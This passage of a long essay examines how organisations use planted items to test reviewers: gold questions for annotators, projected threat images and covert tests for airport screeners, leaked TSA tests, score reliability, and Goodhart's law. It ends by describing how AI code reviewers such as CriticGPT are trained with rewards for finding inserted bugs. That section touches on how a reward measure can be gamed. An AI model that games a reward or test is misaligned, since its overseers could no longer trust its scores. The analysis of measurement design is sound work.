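Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study people who compare chatbot answers to produce training data for AI models. In their scheme, workers earn a bonus if their answers to the gold questions suggest they made enough effort. They conclude that gold questions should have almost certain answers and a format similar to that of ordinary questions. In trials on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, such questions revealed workers' behaviour better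 than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to choose.

Both conditions may be hard to satisfy at once. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so when the better one is certain, the gap between them is likely to be unusually wide. Workers could learn to take care with these easy pairs and guess at the rest. The gun on top of the purse has a similar problem, because nothing is wrong with the picture but the gun is much too obvious.

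Liu and colleagues also prove that adding gold questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because workers adjust their effort to the test. With *n* gold questions, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), whereas the chance of error in an ordinary statistical test falls exponentially. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would therefore reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

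### Making planted items harder to recognise

Rahman's condition is that no shortcut works better for the reviewer than doing the job. An organisation can get closer to meeting it in several ways, but removing one sign that an item was planted sometimes creates another.

Composite images avoid artifacts most thoroughly. Staff combine a threat with a stored X-ray image of a bag in advance, look at the result, and discard it if it looks wrong or is too easy. This works only where screeners can't see the real bags, as is common with checked baggage. Composites are also easier to memorise than threats projected into passengers' own bags, because the bag repeats along with the threat. A screener may remember the bag without having noticed the threat. An airport that uses composites therefore needs a larger library or has to replace its images more often.

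At a cabin checkpoint, the software can instead choose bags with more complex images. Riz à Porta and colleagues found artifacts in only 6% of images with at least medium complexity, compared with 24% of all images. They suggest using an existing algorithm that estimates clutter from the fine detail in an image and opacity from the share of dark pixels. An airport would have to calibrate the algorithm for its own X-ray machines and compare the results with screeners' ratings.

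The software should still plant some threats in simple bags and trays. Otherwise screeners would learn that these never contain one, and a reward for catching planted threats would give them no reason to look there.

Harder images also require a new pass mark. A screener who used to catch 85% of planted threats might now catch 75%. With 58 images a month, that person would fall below an 80% target in about four months out of five, despite being no worse at the job. But harder images make scores more informative, because fewer screeners are close to 100%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 when the average catch rate was below 90%.

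Replacing images faster is the obvious remedy for memorising. If the airport replaced half of each library every year instead of a tenth, the average screener would see each object about three times before it was removed, instead of 14. A larger library would also help: with 6,000 images of 1,500 objects, a screener who saw 690 planted images a year would see only about 37% of the objects in that time. The new images have to show different devices, because photographing the same 150 bombs from new angles would do little to stop screeners from learning them.

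Online companies face the same trade-off between secrecy and cost. Checco and colleagues estimate that increasing the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job. Cheaper countermeasures mostly failed. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in their simulations, and sending each ordinary question to more workers added to the cost but had little effect on the tool. Flagging people who rush through ordinary questions would catch some honest but quick workers, and cheats could avoid suspicion by working on several tasks at once.

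Computer-generated questions would be the best solution if they differed enough from one another, because then no gold question would ever be repeated. But they take a lot of work to design, and the tool can match questions that differ only in small details.

Another approach is to choose the test items after the work is done. Liu and colleagues note that a company can draw its gold questions at random from items that workers have already labelled. An expert then checks those answers. Workers can't recognise a test item that hasn't been chosen yet, even by counting repeats. This works well when errors are common, but it would be useless for finding bombs in luggage, because a random sample of a million ordinary bags would probably contain none.

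For rare errors, an organisation can reuse real ones from the past, as Evans and colleagues did with their planted mammograms. An airport could reuse the scan of a bag in which staff found a gun. The gun was in the bag when it was scanned, so the image has no artifacts and shows a scenario that actually happened.

Past finds are a biased sample, however. They leave out whatever screeners missed, and they include many guns that passengers forgot to take out but hardly any bombs. Scans of realistic devices that screeners missed in covert tests would fill part of this gap. Like composites, these scans show a whole bag, so an airport could use them only where screeners don't see the luggage itself.

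## Protecting the test from managers who are judged by it

Screeners can catch a planted item without recognising it if someone warns them it is coming. In a covert test, the warning may well come from a manager, who often knows when the testers will arrive and whose airport looks better if the screeners catch the testers.

### Cameras on the testers at San Francisco

In February 2003 a security breach at San Francisco International Airport led to the evacuation of its largest terminal, which disrupted more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Twenty days later, ABC News ran unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. The TSA's deputy director at the airport then arranged for the control room to warn checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began.

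The warnings soon included testers' descriptions and locations, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Between August 2003 and May 2004, staff followed testers through the airport on surveillance cameras and on foot, and passed this information to the checkpoints. Four rounds of official tests took place in those months. The control-room staff worked for Covenant Aviation Security, the private company contracted to screen passengers there.

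TSA managers at the airport said they had told the control room to keep its cameras on testers so that it could direct the response to breaches. That makes some sense, because if a tester gets a fake bomb past a checkpoint, staff who can still see the tester may not need to evacuate another terminal. But this reason doesn't explain why a checkpoint needed the tester's description beforehand. The inspector general concluded that the broadcasts were meant to help supervisors identify testers and "to facilitate passing the covert penetration tests".

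The managers denied ordering anyone to broadcast descriptions and blamed Covenant's employees, who produced evidence that a TSA manager had given the orders orally. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) attributes the tip-offs to the TSA's second-in-command at the airport.

The inspector general did not establish that anyone did this for pay. After an expensive evacuation and an embarrassing visit from journalists, managers may have feared another public failure. If so, taking test results out of their bonuses would not have removed the temptation.

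The descriptions stopped in May 2004, when a Covenant employee in the control room refused to pass them on and urged the company's managers to intervene. The managers ordered their staff to stop and got the TSA's managers to agree to do the same. But until January 2005, the control room still told checkpoint supervisors when tests were starting. Under the protocol introduced then, the TSA still tells the control room that testing has begun, but the control room may not tell the supervisors. This is an improvement, though it relies on the same control room to keep the tests secret. It also came too late to remove doubts about the airport, whose screeners did much better than others in 2006.

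### Warnings that travelled between airports

In February 2004, screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, also knew about covert tests in advance. AviationPros reports that colleagues had told them the testers' gender and race, which weapons they carried and where they hid them. According to a TSA spokesman, some Jackson screeners had seen the testers while on temporary assignment at two other airports in the state, and talked about it when they returned. The inspector general was less sure where the information came from, but found that it had reached people "at all levels" of the TSA's staff at the airport, according to the Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007).

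In April 2006, the inspector general's staff had begun testing 14 airports and had reached the third, Jacksonville, when a TSA communications office emailed a warning to about 388 employees across the country. The email said that two people with a stack of fake IDs were testing security in Jacksonville. They had already passed a checkpoint in Charleston with a boarding pass whose date they had changed. The email also said that one of them was a woman whose ID showed someone of a different race.

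A senior TSA official recalled the email after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. At least four TSA officials who received it worked at airports that the testers had not yet visited. Nobody at the TSA told the inspector general about the email, though the inspector general had 11 airports left to test and could have sent different testers.

In 2007, while the inspector general was investigating, the head of the TSA told a House committee that "there is no tip off and no cheating" (TSA, 2007). The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that TSA officials had compromised the tests and made no effort to report it. The TSA replied that people outside the agency had spread the warning first, and that the duty officer who passed it on thought the testers might be impostors. The inspector general answered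 that nobody had alerted law enforcement, as anyone who really suspected impostors would have done.

That is a good reason to think the TSA knew the tests were official. It is weaker evidence that the sender wanted screeners to pass, and the inspector general did not show that the email changed any result. Whatever the sender intended, the failure to report the leak is hard to excuse, because one phone call would have let the testers change their plans.

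It isn't publicly known how common such leaks were. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) examined whether screeners at Jackson and other airports had received advance notice of tests, but the department kept the findings secret, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Lawmaker wants more info on TSA's covert testing* (2008).

### The same tests with different testers

The strongest evidence that local control inflates scores comes from an audit of the TSA's covert tests. In 2015, local staff ran most of these tests, using people they recruited themselves. To check the results, headquarters hired a contractor to run the same kind of tests at 40 airports. GAO reported in 2016 that the results differed at most of these airports and that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. The TSA concluded that the local tests had probably overstated screeners' performance.

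Officials suspected that screeners had recognised the local testers. They had already wondered why some airports did so much better than others on the same tests. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find testers the screeners didn't know. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs staff. A smaller airport tended to use new hires and people from agencies such as the National Guard and the FBI.

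The government classifies the results, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. The contractor also tested later than the local staff, and screeners' performance could have changed in between. But the TSA was retraining its screeners in 2015, which should have improved their results if it had any effect.

Headquarters told airport directors about the results and kept the contractor on for another six months, during which the gap narrowed. The TSA attributed this to better communication with the directors and local test staff. Local staff may have taken more care to keep tests secret once they knew someone would compare the results. Screeners could also have become familiar with the contractor's testers, which would narrow the gap without improving the local tests.

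The gap remained in 2018. The TSA had set up headquarters teams to travel to airports and repeat some of the local tests, and GAO compared the results using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates than the local testers in all three six-month periods. The difference exceeded the TSA's secret limit both for items hidden on the body and for items in carry-on bags. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit.

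This pattern supports the idea that screeners recognised the testers, because those who screen checked baggage often can't see whose bag it is. Easier tests by local teams could instead explain the gap. About 80 teams assembled their own fake bombs and test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, and some of these were probably easier to spot. But the teams did this for checked baggage too, where the gap was small.

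GAO's staff also watched 22 tests run by local and headquarters teams. Screeners passed every local test but failed many of the headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he usually did. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. Carelessness like this can inflate a score even when no one intends to cheat.

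### Who runs the test and who knows about it

An organisation should therefore leave any test that affects a manager's reputation to people who don't work for that manager. Local tests are still useful for practice, since they are easier to run often and screeners get feedback soon afterwards. But an airport that uses covert tests to decide bonuses or dismissals, or to judge its managers, should rely on results from an outside team. Likewise, a supervisor whose team is judged by its TIP catch rate shouldn't be able to change the image library or the time screeners have to respond.

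The outside team should also choose the testers. Under TSA guidance from 2016 and 2017, local staff are not to recruit testers from the airport they are testing, so neighbouring airports could exchange testers. The agency's inspection office, which runs separate covert tests, doesn't let its testers return to an airport within a set period and requires them to have a detailed story about why they are travelling. These precautions should extend to bags and fake weapons, since screeners can recognise those as easily as a face.

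Local police need to know about an airport test in advance, because they could hurt someone if they mistook a tester for an attacker. TSA's *Covert Testing* says the inspection office told local police on the morning of a test but did not tell the agency's local managers until testing had started. When GAO observed the office's tests years later, the airport's federal security director heard about them immediately beforehand.

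In 2009, the DHS Office of Inspector General decided to keep giving directors advance notice of its own tests, as a courtesy and to avoid disrupting the airport. That seems too generous after San Francisco, where the director's deputy had arranged for checkpoints to be warned of tests. Telling the director just before the test begins would solve most of the practical problems and leave much less time for a leak.

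News also spreads after the first test, so the inspection office tests several checkpoints at the same moment and leaves the airport after the first round. After the leak at Jackson, the TSA ended its practice of testing several nearby airports at roughly the same time. Local coordinators are supposed to vary the day and hour so that screeners don't learn when to expect a test.

None of this will prevent every leak. The testers should keep a list of who knew about each test and when, and anyone who hears of a leak should have to tell them immediately so that they can change the plan or discard the result. Employees also need a safe way to report a manager who tips people off. In San Francisco, the descriptions stopped only after a junior employee refused to take part, and the inspector general's chronology of the case includes a screener's lawsuit for wrongful dismissal.

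### Using a second team to audit the first

A second testing team can show that something is wrong even if nobody admits to a leak. It should use the same threats, hidden in the same way, in the same period, because otherwise a difference in catch rates may only mean that one team's tests were harder. It also needs to run enough tests. If screeners at an airport catch 70% of test items and each team runs 12 tests, the two catch rates will differ by more than 10 points about half the time by chance. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, each team would need about 80 tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Most airports would have to combine several years of results, so this comparison is better for judging the whole programme than one manager.

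The TSA nevertheless used the comparison to judge managers. From the 2018 fiscal year, the annual appraisals of airport and regional directors required local and headquarters results to be close. A director therefore no longer gains by inflating the local score alone. But suppose local testers report 80%, headquarters finds 60% and the permitted gap is 10 points. The director can make the local tests more secret, so that both rates come out near 60%, or help screeners recognise the headquarters team, so that both come out near 80%. Either choice satisfies the requirement, but the second makes the airport look better. There is no public evidence that a director did this, but the requirement is only safe if directors can't influence the headquarters team's results.

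Senior officials had a stake in the scores too. The TSA reported the local detection rates every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' performance for the White House. It used these rates to show how well it was doing, although they were the less trustworthy of its two sets of results. In October 2018 it told the budget office that it was reviewing the quality of the figures.

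According to GAO, that review found that neither team's results were reliable enough for national analysis. The TSA stopped using headquarters teams to check local results in December 2018, and in March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, in which specially trained teams use standardised test items at a nationally representative sample of airports. This should give a better national figure, but a sample can't show which of the other airports have inflated their scores.

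A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Aviation Risk Mitigation and Security Act*, would require headquarters-based covert testing. The TSA would have to test every airport in its highest-risk category at least once a year, according to PolicySoup's *ARMS Act*. Its sponsors introduced the bill in June 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026.

### When results are missing

A manager can also protect a score by not reporting it. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of US airports sent no TIP results. Officials mainly blamed equipment, which is plausible given the problems with both old and new X-ray machines. Some of these airports were seasonal or had lost their commercial flights, but officials couldn't tell GAO how many. Their agency had no routine way of checking whether every airport had reported, so it couldn't have distinguished an airport with a broken machine from one whose managers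 were withholding bad results.

By the next year all the larger airports were reporting their results, but non-reporting had generally grown worse at the smallest ones. Other airports may have sent only part of their results. The missing results also affected the test, because the TSA used the results to decide which images were too easy and needed replacing.

Missing results need not distort a national average very much. If the airports that reported caught 85% of planted items and the missing 14% caught only 60%, the average across all airports would be 81.5%. But the manager of a weak airport can hide the whole problem by sending nothing. Headquarters rewards managers for losing bad results if it leaves missing months out, but counting those months as failures punishes airports for having old machines.

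A fairer rule is to accept a gap only if staff reported the fault when it happened and the fault appears in the machine's log. The inspection office has a similar rule for covert tests. It decides before testing begins which results it will exclude, so nobody can drop a test because of how it turned out. An airport with a genuine fault should get extra covert tests from an outside team until its machines are working, and its managers should get no bonus for TIP results they can't produce.

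## Checking that the score still tracks detection of real errors

A catch rate can be misleading even if nobody leaks a test or withholds a result. It may be unreliable, meaning too noisy to separate good reviewers from lucky ones, or it may be invalid, meaning it consistently measures something irrelevant, such as memory for the image library. Reliability comes first, because a score that is mostly luck can't predict much.

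### How many planted items make a reliable score

Buser and colleagues used the split-half method to estimate reliability from their four years of TIP data. If a score reflects skill, two halves of the same screener's results should agree. They ordered each screener's planted images by date, paired neighbouring ones, and randomly assigned one image from each pair to each half, so that both halves covered the same weeks. They then calculated every screener's catch rate in each half and correlated the two sets of rates. A correlation near 1 means the score mostly reflects lasting differences between people, and a correlation of 0 means it is all luck. Since any one split might be a fluke, they repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results.

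Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full score. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for length:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. The formula explains the airport's averages of 125, 214 and 481 images for reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A test with a reliability of 0.8 must be 1.71 times as long as one with a reliability of 0.7, and a test with a reliability of 0.9 must be about 3.85 times as long. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore requires three times as many extra images as going from 0.7 to 0.8.

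The formula comes from research on standardised tests, in which everyone answers similar questions. Cabin TIP is much less uniform, because the software projects each threat into a different bag and the airport changes its library over time, so Buser and colleagues checked the formula against their data. They used the reliability of 25 images per half to predict the reliability of 5 to 50 images, and the predictions matched the real figures in all eight half-years. A manager can therefore use the formula to calculate how many images an airport needs, as long as the starting figure comes from that airport's own logs.

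Not every airport will get such good results. When Hofer and Schwaninger compared the catch rates of 333 cabin baggage screeners on even and odd days, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Correcting the seven-month correlation for the fact that each half contains only half the data raises it to 0.50, which is too low for judging individual screeners. Among 74 checked-baggage screeners, the same comparison gave 0.70 with one month of data and more than 0.9 with six.

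Checked-baggage screeners saw each bomb in a fixed bag and position, which removed much of the luck from their scores. Their images were also harder than those the cabin screeners saw. The cabin screeners had practised on their image library for several weeks before the study began, and nearly all scored close to the maximum.

### When everyone scores well

High scores are good for an airport if they reflect skill, but they make it harder to tell screeners apart. Suppose screeners catch 85% of planted images on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each screener sees 100 images, luck adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the scores have a reliability of 0.67. If the average instead rises to 95% and the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the standard deviation from luck falls to about 2.2 points. That is now larger than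 the spread in true rates, so reliability drops to 0.46.

Much the same happened at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Over the four years, the measurement error shrank but the real differences between screeners shrank faster, so the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Over the same period, the share of screeners who saw too few images for a reliability of 0.8, the usual minimum when a score has consequences, rose from 25% to 82%, partly because more staff were working part-time elsewhere.

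The rise in catch rates could reflect familiarity with the library, experience, training or better hiring, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations with the data they had. An airport that pays bonuses for the rise could therefore be paying for better security or only for screeners' ability to remember the library.

Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, especially the easy ones, when the average catch rate approaches 90%. That restores the differences between screeners' scores but makes the scores no longer comparable with those from earlier years. If the average then falls from 91% to 84%, the airport can't tell how much of the drop comes from the harder images.

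### A good screener who fails

A screener catches 88% of planted items in the long run. The airport plants 20 items a month in this screener's work and sends anyone who catches fewer than 80% to retraining. The screener fails by missing at least five of the 20, which happens by chance in about 8% of months. Over a year, the screener has about a 65% chance of failing at least once.

The table compares this with a month of 100 items, and adds a weaker screener who really does need help.

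| | 20 items a month | 100 items a month |
|---|---|---|
| Screener who catches 88%: chance of failing in a month | 8% | 0.7% |
| Same screener: chance of failing at least once in a year | 65% | 8% |
| Screener who catches 72%: chance of passing in a month | 30% | 4% |

With 20 items, an airport with 100 screeners like the first one would fail about eight of them every month. It would also pass the weak screener almost one month in three. If an authority dismissed everyone who failed twice in a year, it would lose many competent screeners.

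An airport that can't plant more items can judge each screener on five months of results, which brings the total to 100 planted items. But a screener who suddenly gets worse may then go unnoticed for longer. The airport can still use monthly scores to prompt a conversation or a practice session.

Even a reliable score is an imprecise measure of any one person. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of everyone's scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 3.3 points, so a screener who scores 80% could have a true rate from about 74% to 86%. Dismissing a screener who scores 79% and keeping one who scores 81% would be close to choosing at random.

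### Do high scorers find more real objects?

To test whether TIP scores are valid, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with their results in almost 1,200 covert tests, each with a prohibited item hidden in cabin baggage. For each covert test, they used the same screener's TIP results from the half-year before and after it. Their model allowed for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

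An increase of one standard deviation in TIP score multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by 1.46, according to the detailed results (the text gives 1.48). Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests overall. If that is the rate for a screener with an average TIP score, one who scores a standard deviation higher would pass about 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation lower would pass about 72%. That difference is large enough to be useful and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

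The catch rate was higher in TIP than in the covert tests, which fits Riz à Porta and colleagues' finding that easy bags inflate the score.

Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, had less encouraging results when they compared TIP scores with covert tests. According to Buser and colleagues, they found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP was still unclear. The study mainly tested whether a short tablet test with 72 simulated bags could predict TSA officers' checkpoint performance. It could, although when presenting the work in 2017 Mitroff and colleagues declared that two of them co-owned a company that assesses security performance.

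These findings conflict less than they seem to. Each screener takes so few covert tests that the results are mostly luck, which weakens any correlation with TIP scores. Suppose that screeners' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 8 points around an average of 79%, and that each screener takes 2.5 tests, as at the European airport. The reliability of a screener's covert-test record would then be about 0.09. Even if TIP measured the same skill with a reliability of 0.9, the two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.29. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore fairly impressive, and a small study could easily find no correlation.

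The study by Buser and colleagues is the better evidence because it is large and accounts for difficulty, but it isn't conclusive for an organisation that wants to raise the stakes. Neither TIP nor the covert tests counted false alarms, so some of the link between them may come from some screeners flagging more bags of every kind.

Comparing screeners with each other also can't show whether a rise in scores over time reflects better detection. Suppose every screener memorises the library and gains eight points. The best screeners would still score highest and do best in covert tests, so the correlation would be as strong as before, even though the airport would find no more bombs. Buser and colleagues suggest that TIP data can also be used to compare performance over time, but their analysis supports this much less well than it supports comparing screeners with each other.

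### Covert tests are a proxy too

A covert test is closer to a real attack than a projected image is, but it still measures how screeners handle the objects, bags and hiding places that testers choose. In the study by Buser and colleagues, these choices mattered more than the screener did. The odds of passing were 88% lower on the hardest tests than on the easiest, a larger effect than a difference of five standard deviations in TIP score. Some of this may be hindsight, because the quality control team re-rated each test's difficulty after learning the result, and people tend to judge a missed bomb as well hidden.

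Testers may also choose the wrong threats. GAO found in 2019 that the TSA office responsible for tests by local staff chose scenarios largely by professional judgment. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the lanes for expedited screening, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. Officials said they wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures, which is reasonable for a test of whether officers follow the rules. But an airport can pass such a test and still be weak against the attacks it is most likely to face.

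Screeners sometimes fail a test for reasons that have little to do with their performance. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) describes tests in which an inspector checked in a suitcase with a simulated bomb. If faulty equipment caused a failure, the TSA treated the test as invalid and did not record the cause. Officials explained that the fake bomb might have been badly made, in which case the machine correctly did not react, and that a failure often has several causes. This does make failures hard to diagnose, but leaving out equipment failures makes it impossible to learn how often the machines are at fault.

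Different tests can give very different results. Bannister, writing for the security trade site IFSEC Global, reported in 2017 that undercover officers had got mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints more than 70% of the time, and 95% of the time two years earlier. The European screeners missed 21% of test items. These tests used different testers, items and hiding places, so the results don't show whether American screeners are worse.

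Covert tests also become less trustworthy when people know they are coming, as the contractor's retests at 40 American airports in 2015 suggested. In 2005, GAO warned that test results alone can't fully measure an individual screener's performance. The best way to check a TIP score is therefore to compare it with several imperfect measures that have different weaknesses. If they all show the same trend, an airport has much better grounds for believing it.

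### Four ways a score loses its meaning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a goal and its measure can break down when someone optimises the measure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Here the goal is finding real errors and the measure is the catch rate. Identifying the variant matters because the remedies differ and only some variants involve dishonest reviewers.

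**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If a score is skill plus luck, picking the highest scorers also favors lucky people. Suppose screeners average 88%, the reliability of their scores is 0.7, and someone scores 98%. The best estimate of that person's true rate is 88 + 0.7 × 10, or 95%. A screener who scores 70% probably has a true rate of about 75%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because statistics can correct for it. An airport can make this correction before deciding on a bonus or dismissal.

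The correction works only if extreme errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that errors with a long enough tail can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. Luck alone won't do this, because a catch rate can't go above 100%, but a leak of the image library could. If five weak screeners out of 100 at an airport obtain the library and score 100%, the top five scores may belong to the worst screeners there.

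**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is faster than it can handle. Suppose an airport finds that screeners who catch 85% of planted images do better in covert tests than those who catch 75%, and then raises the pass mark to 97%. The last few images that a good screener misses may be badly made or almost impossible to see, and the quickest way to catch them is to memorise them. The airport can't tell from its earlier results whether a screener at 98% finds more real threats than one at 94%.

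**Causal Goodhart** happens when the organisation changes what produces the score. For example, an airport manager notices that screeners with high TIP scores also do well in covert tests, and so trains everyone on images from the TIP library. Scores rise because screeners recognise the images, but the general skill that used to produce high scores does not improve. Nobody has cheated, and the manager may believe the training worked.

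Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a more benign version. If a teacher improves pupils' general test-taking skills, the correlation between two tests may fall because pupils now differ less in the skill that linked them. A good training course could likewise bring all screeners up to a high standard, so that the remaining differences in their scores were mostly luck. TIP scores would then stop predicting covert-test results even though the airport had become safer. An organisation should therefore track how many test items its reviewers find, as well as whether the same reviewers do well on both tests.

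**Adversarial Goodhart** involves people with their own goals. A screener who wants the bonus looks for artifacts or asks colleagues about new images, and a manager who wants a good appraisal warns checkpoint staff about a covert test. Manheim and Garrabrant compare one form of this to a story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. The reviewing equivalent would be a supervisor who earns a bonus for each planted item the team catches and sets the software to insert more of the easy ones. The organisation has to remove the opportunity for this behaviour or reduce the reward, because people can adapt to any statistical correction they know about.

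These variants often occur together. A reviewer may get a top score through a mix of luck, a memorised library and a helpful colleague, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Setting up an independent test

An organisation should start monitoring before it attaches consequences to the score, so that it has a baseline for later results. It needs an independent measure that reviewers and their managers have no reason to inflate.

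Covert tests by an outside team are the obvious choice for an airport. The team should report results for whole checkpoints or airports, and the results shouldn't affect bonuses or appraisals. American screeners must retrain after failing a covert test, so the tests there do carry a consequence, though a mild one.

A computer test with unfamiliar images is cheaper and can include harmless bags, so it also measures false alarms. But screeners know they are taking it. Some won't try very hard if nothing depends on the result, and others may concentrate better than they do after three hours at a checkpoint. This matters less for tracking changes in detection than for estimating its true level, provided that screeners approach the test the same way each time.

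A third option is to mix new threat images into the ordinary TIP stream without telling screeners which ones don't count towards their catch rate. Screeners would have the same reason to look for these as for any other planted image, but would have had no chance to learn them. The new images would still share the flaws of TIP, so an airport would also need some covert tests.

### Watching the gap

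The independent test will usually give a different result from the planted items, as it did at the European airport, so a gap alone is not a concern. The gap matters if it changes after the organisation introduces rewards or penalties. The share of bags that screeners flag helps to explain such a change.

| Catch rate on planted items | Independent test | Share of bags flagged | Most likely explanation |
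|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Screeners have become better at finding threats |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Screeners flag more readily |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Screeners have learned to recognise the planted items |
| Rises | Falls | Steady | Looking for planted items has drawn attention away from real threats |

Comparing improvements in percentage points can be misleading. If the catch rate on planted items rises from 88% to 94%, screeners miss half as many as before. Halving the misses in covert tests with a 79% pass rate would raise that rate to about 90%. A rise to 85% would also be six points, but it would suggest that only part of the improvement carried over.

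The organisation also needs enough independent tests to notice a change. The study by Buser and colleagues included about 150 covert tests per half-year. With that number, the pass rate could differ by up to nine percentage points between two half-years by chance alone. Cutting this to five points would take about 510 tests per half-year. A single airport could compare whole years instead, and a national authority could combine results from its airports.

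### Adding new kinds of planted items

New planted items can separate skill from familiarity, which Buser and colleagues could not do. The distinction matters because a terrorist's bomb will be unfamiliar to screeners. Fox News (2015) quotes an official who attributed a high number of failures at Orlando one June partly to new officers and scheduling changes, and partly to "new, less-familiar threat images". He was reassuring the public, but his explanation is worrying if unfamiliar images really did cause many of the failures.

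New images may be harder than old ones, so simply comparing the two isn't enough. An airport could instead acquire 100 new devices at once, add a random 50 to the library, and lock the other 50 away. A year later, it would start using the second group and compare how often screeners caught each group during the same month. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be about equally difficult, apart from screeners' familiarity with the first.

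If screeners caught 93% of the familiar devices and 81% of the unfamiliar ones, about 12 points of the higher score would come from having seen the devices before. That estimate would be uncertain because some devices are much harder to spot than others. If catch rates for individual devices varied by 15 points, chance could produce a difference of about six points between two groups of 50 devices. Showing the same devices to more screeners would do little to reduce this uncertainty, so the airport should spend its money on more devices.

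The test works best if nobody knows what will be in the next group. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists secrecy, randomisation, varied measures and choosing the measure afterwards among the ways to make metrics harder to game. An airport could choose the measure afterwards by picking at random, at the end of each half-year, which categories of threat count towards bonuses. Screeners would then have little reason to concentrate on guns and neglect knives. But each score would be based on fewer images, so the airport would have to plant more.

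### When to suspend the consequences

The organisation should write down in advance what would make it stop using the score for pay or dismissal. Managers who have already announced that a bonus scheme is a success will find reasons to explain away a bad result. The TSA's limit on the gap between local and headquarters covert test results shows that an agency can set such a threshold beforehand.

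A workable rule for an airport might suspend bonuses and dismissals based on TIP in any of these cases:

- The catch rate on planted items rises while the independent result fails to keep up, by more than chance would explain, in two successive comparisons.
- Screeners catch unfamiliar devices at least ten points less often than familiar ones, in a test with enough devices to rule out chance.
- Scores have become so similar that most screeners no longer see enough images for a reliability of 0.9.
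- Someone has leaked the image library or changed the settings of the software without permission.

The exact limits are a matter of judgment. Requiring two successive comparisons makes it less likely that one unlucky batch of tests will cancel a sound scheme, but it also lets a bad scheme run longer. A leak does not require a second comparison. A hospital or software company using a similar rule would have to set limits that reflect how much harm a missed error does and how many tests it can run.

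Feedback and retraining can continue during a suspension, because neither does much damage if the score is wrong. The airport should also still be able to remove a plainly unsafe screener, based on direct observation and a separate test with unfamiliar images. Before the consequences are restored, the airport should replace the compromised images, and a new round of independent tests should show that the gap has closed. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the score should then decide when to restore them.

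## When the reviewer is an AI model rewarded for finding inserted bugs

Developers can train an AI model to review code much as Ann, in Rahman's example, got Bob to count her till by taking money from it. They put a bug into a working program, ask the model to review it, and reward reviews that report the bug. Under reinforcement learning, the usual method, the model writes several reviews of each program, and the training software adjusts the model to make reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward affects the model more directly than a bonus affects a screener, because each score changes the model itself.

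### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

An early case is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters overlook errors. To train a model that could help them, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

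The same contractor then compared four reviews of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each review caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it included trivial complaints or nonexistent bugs. They then rated its overall quality. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall ratings and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward. Catching the planted bug was therefore only one factor in the reward, and OpenAI had told contractors to favour accurate, concise reviews.

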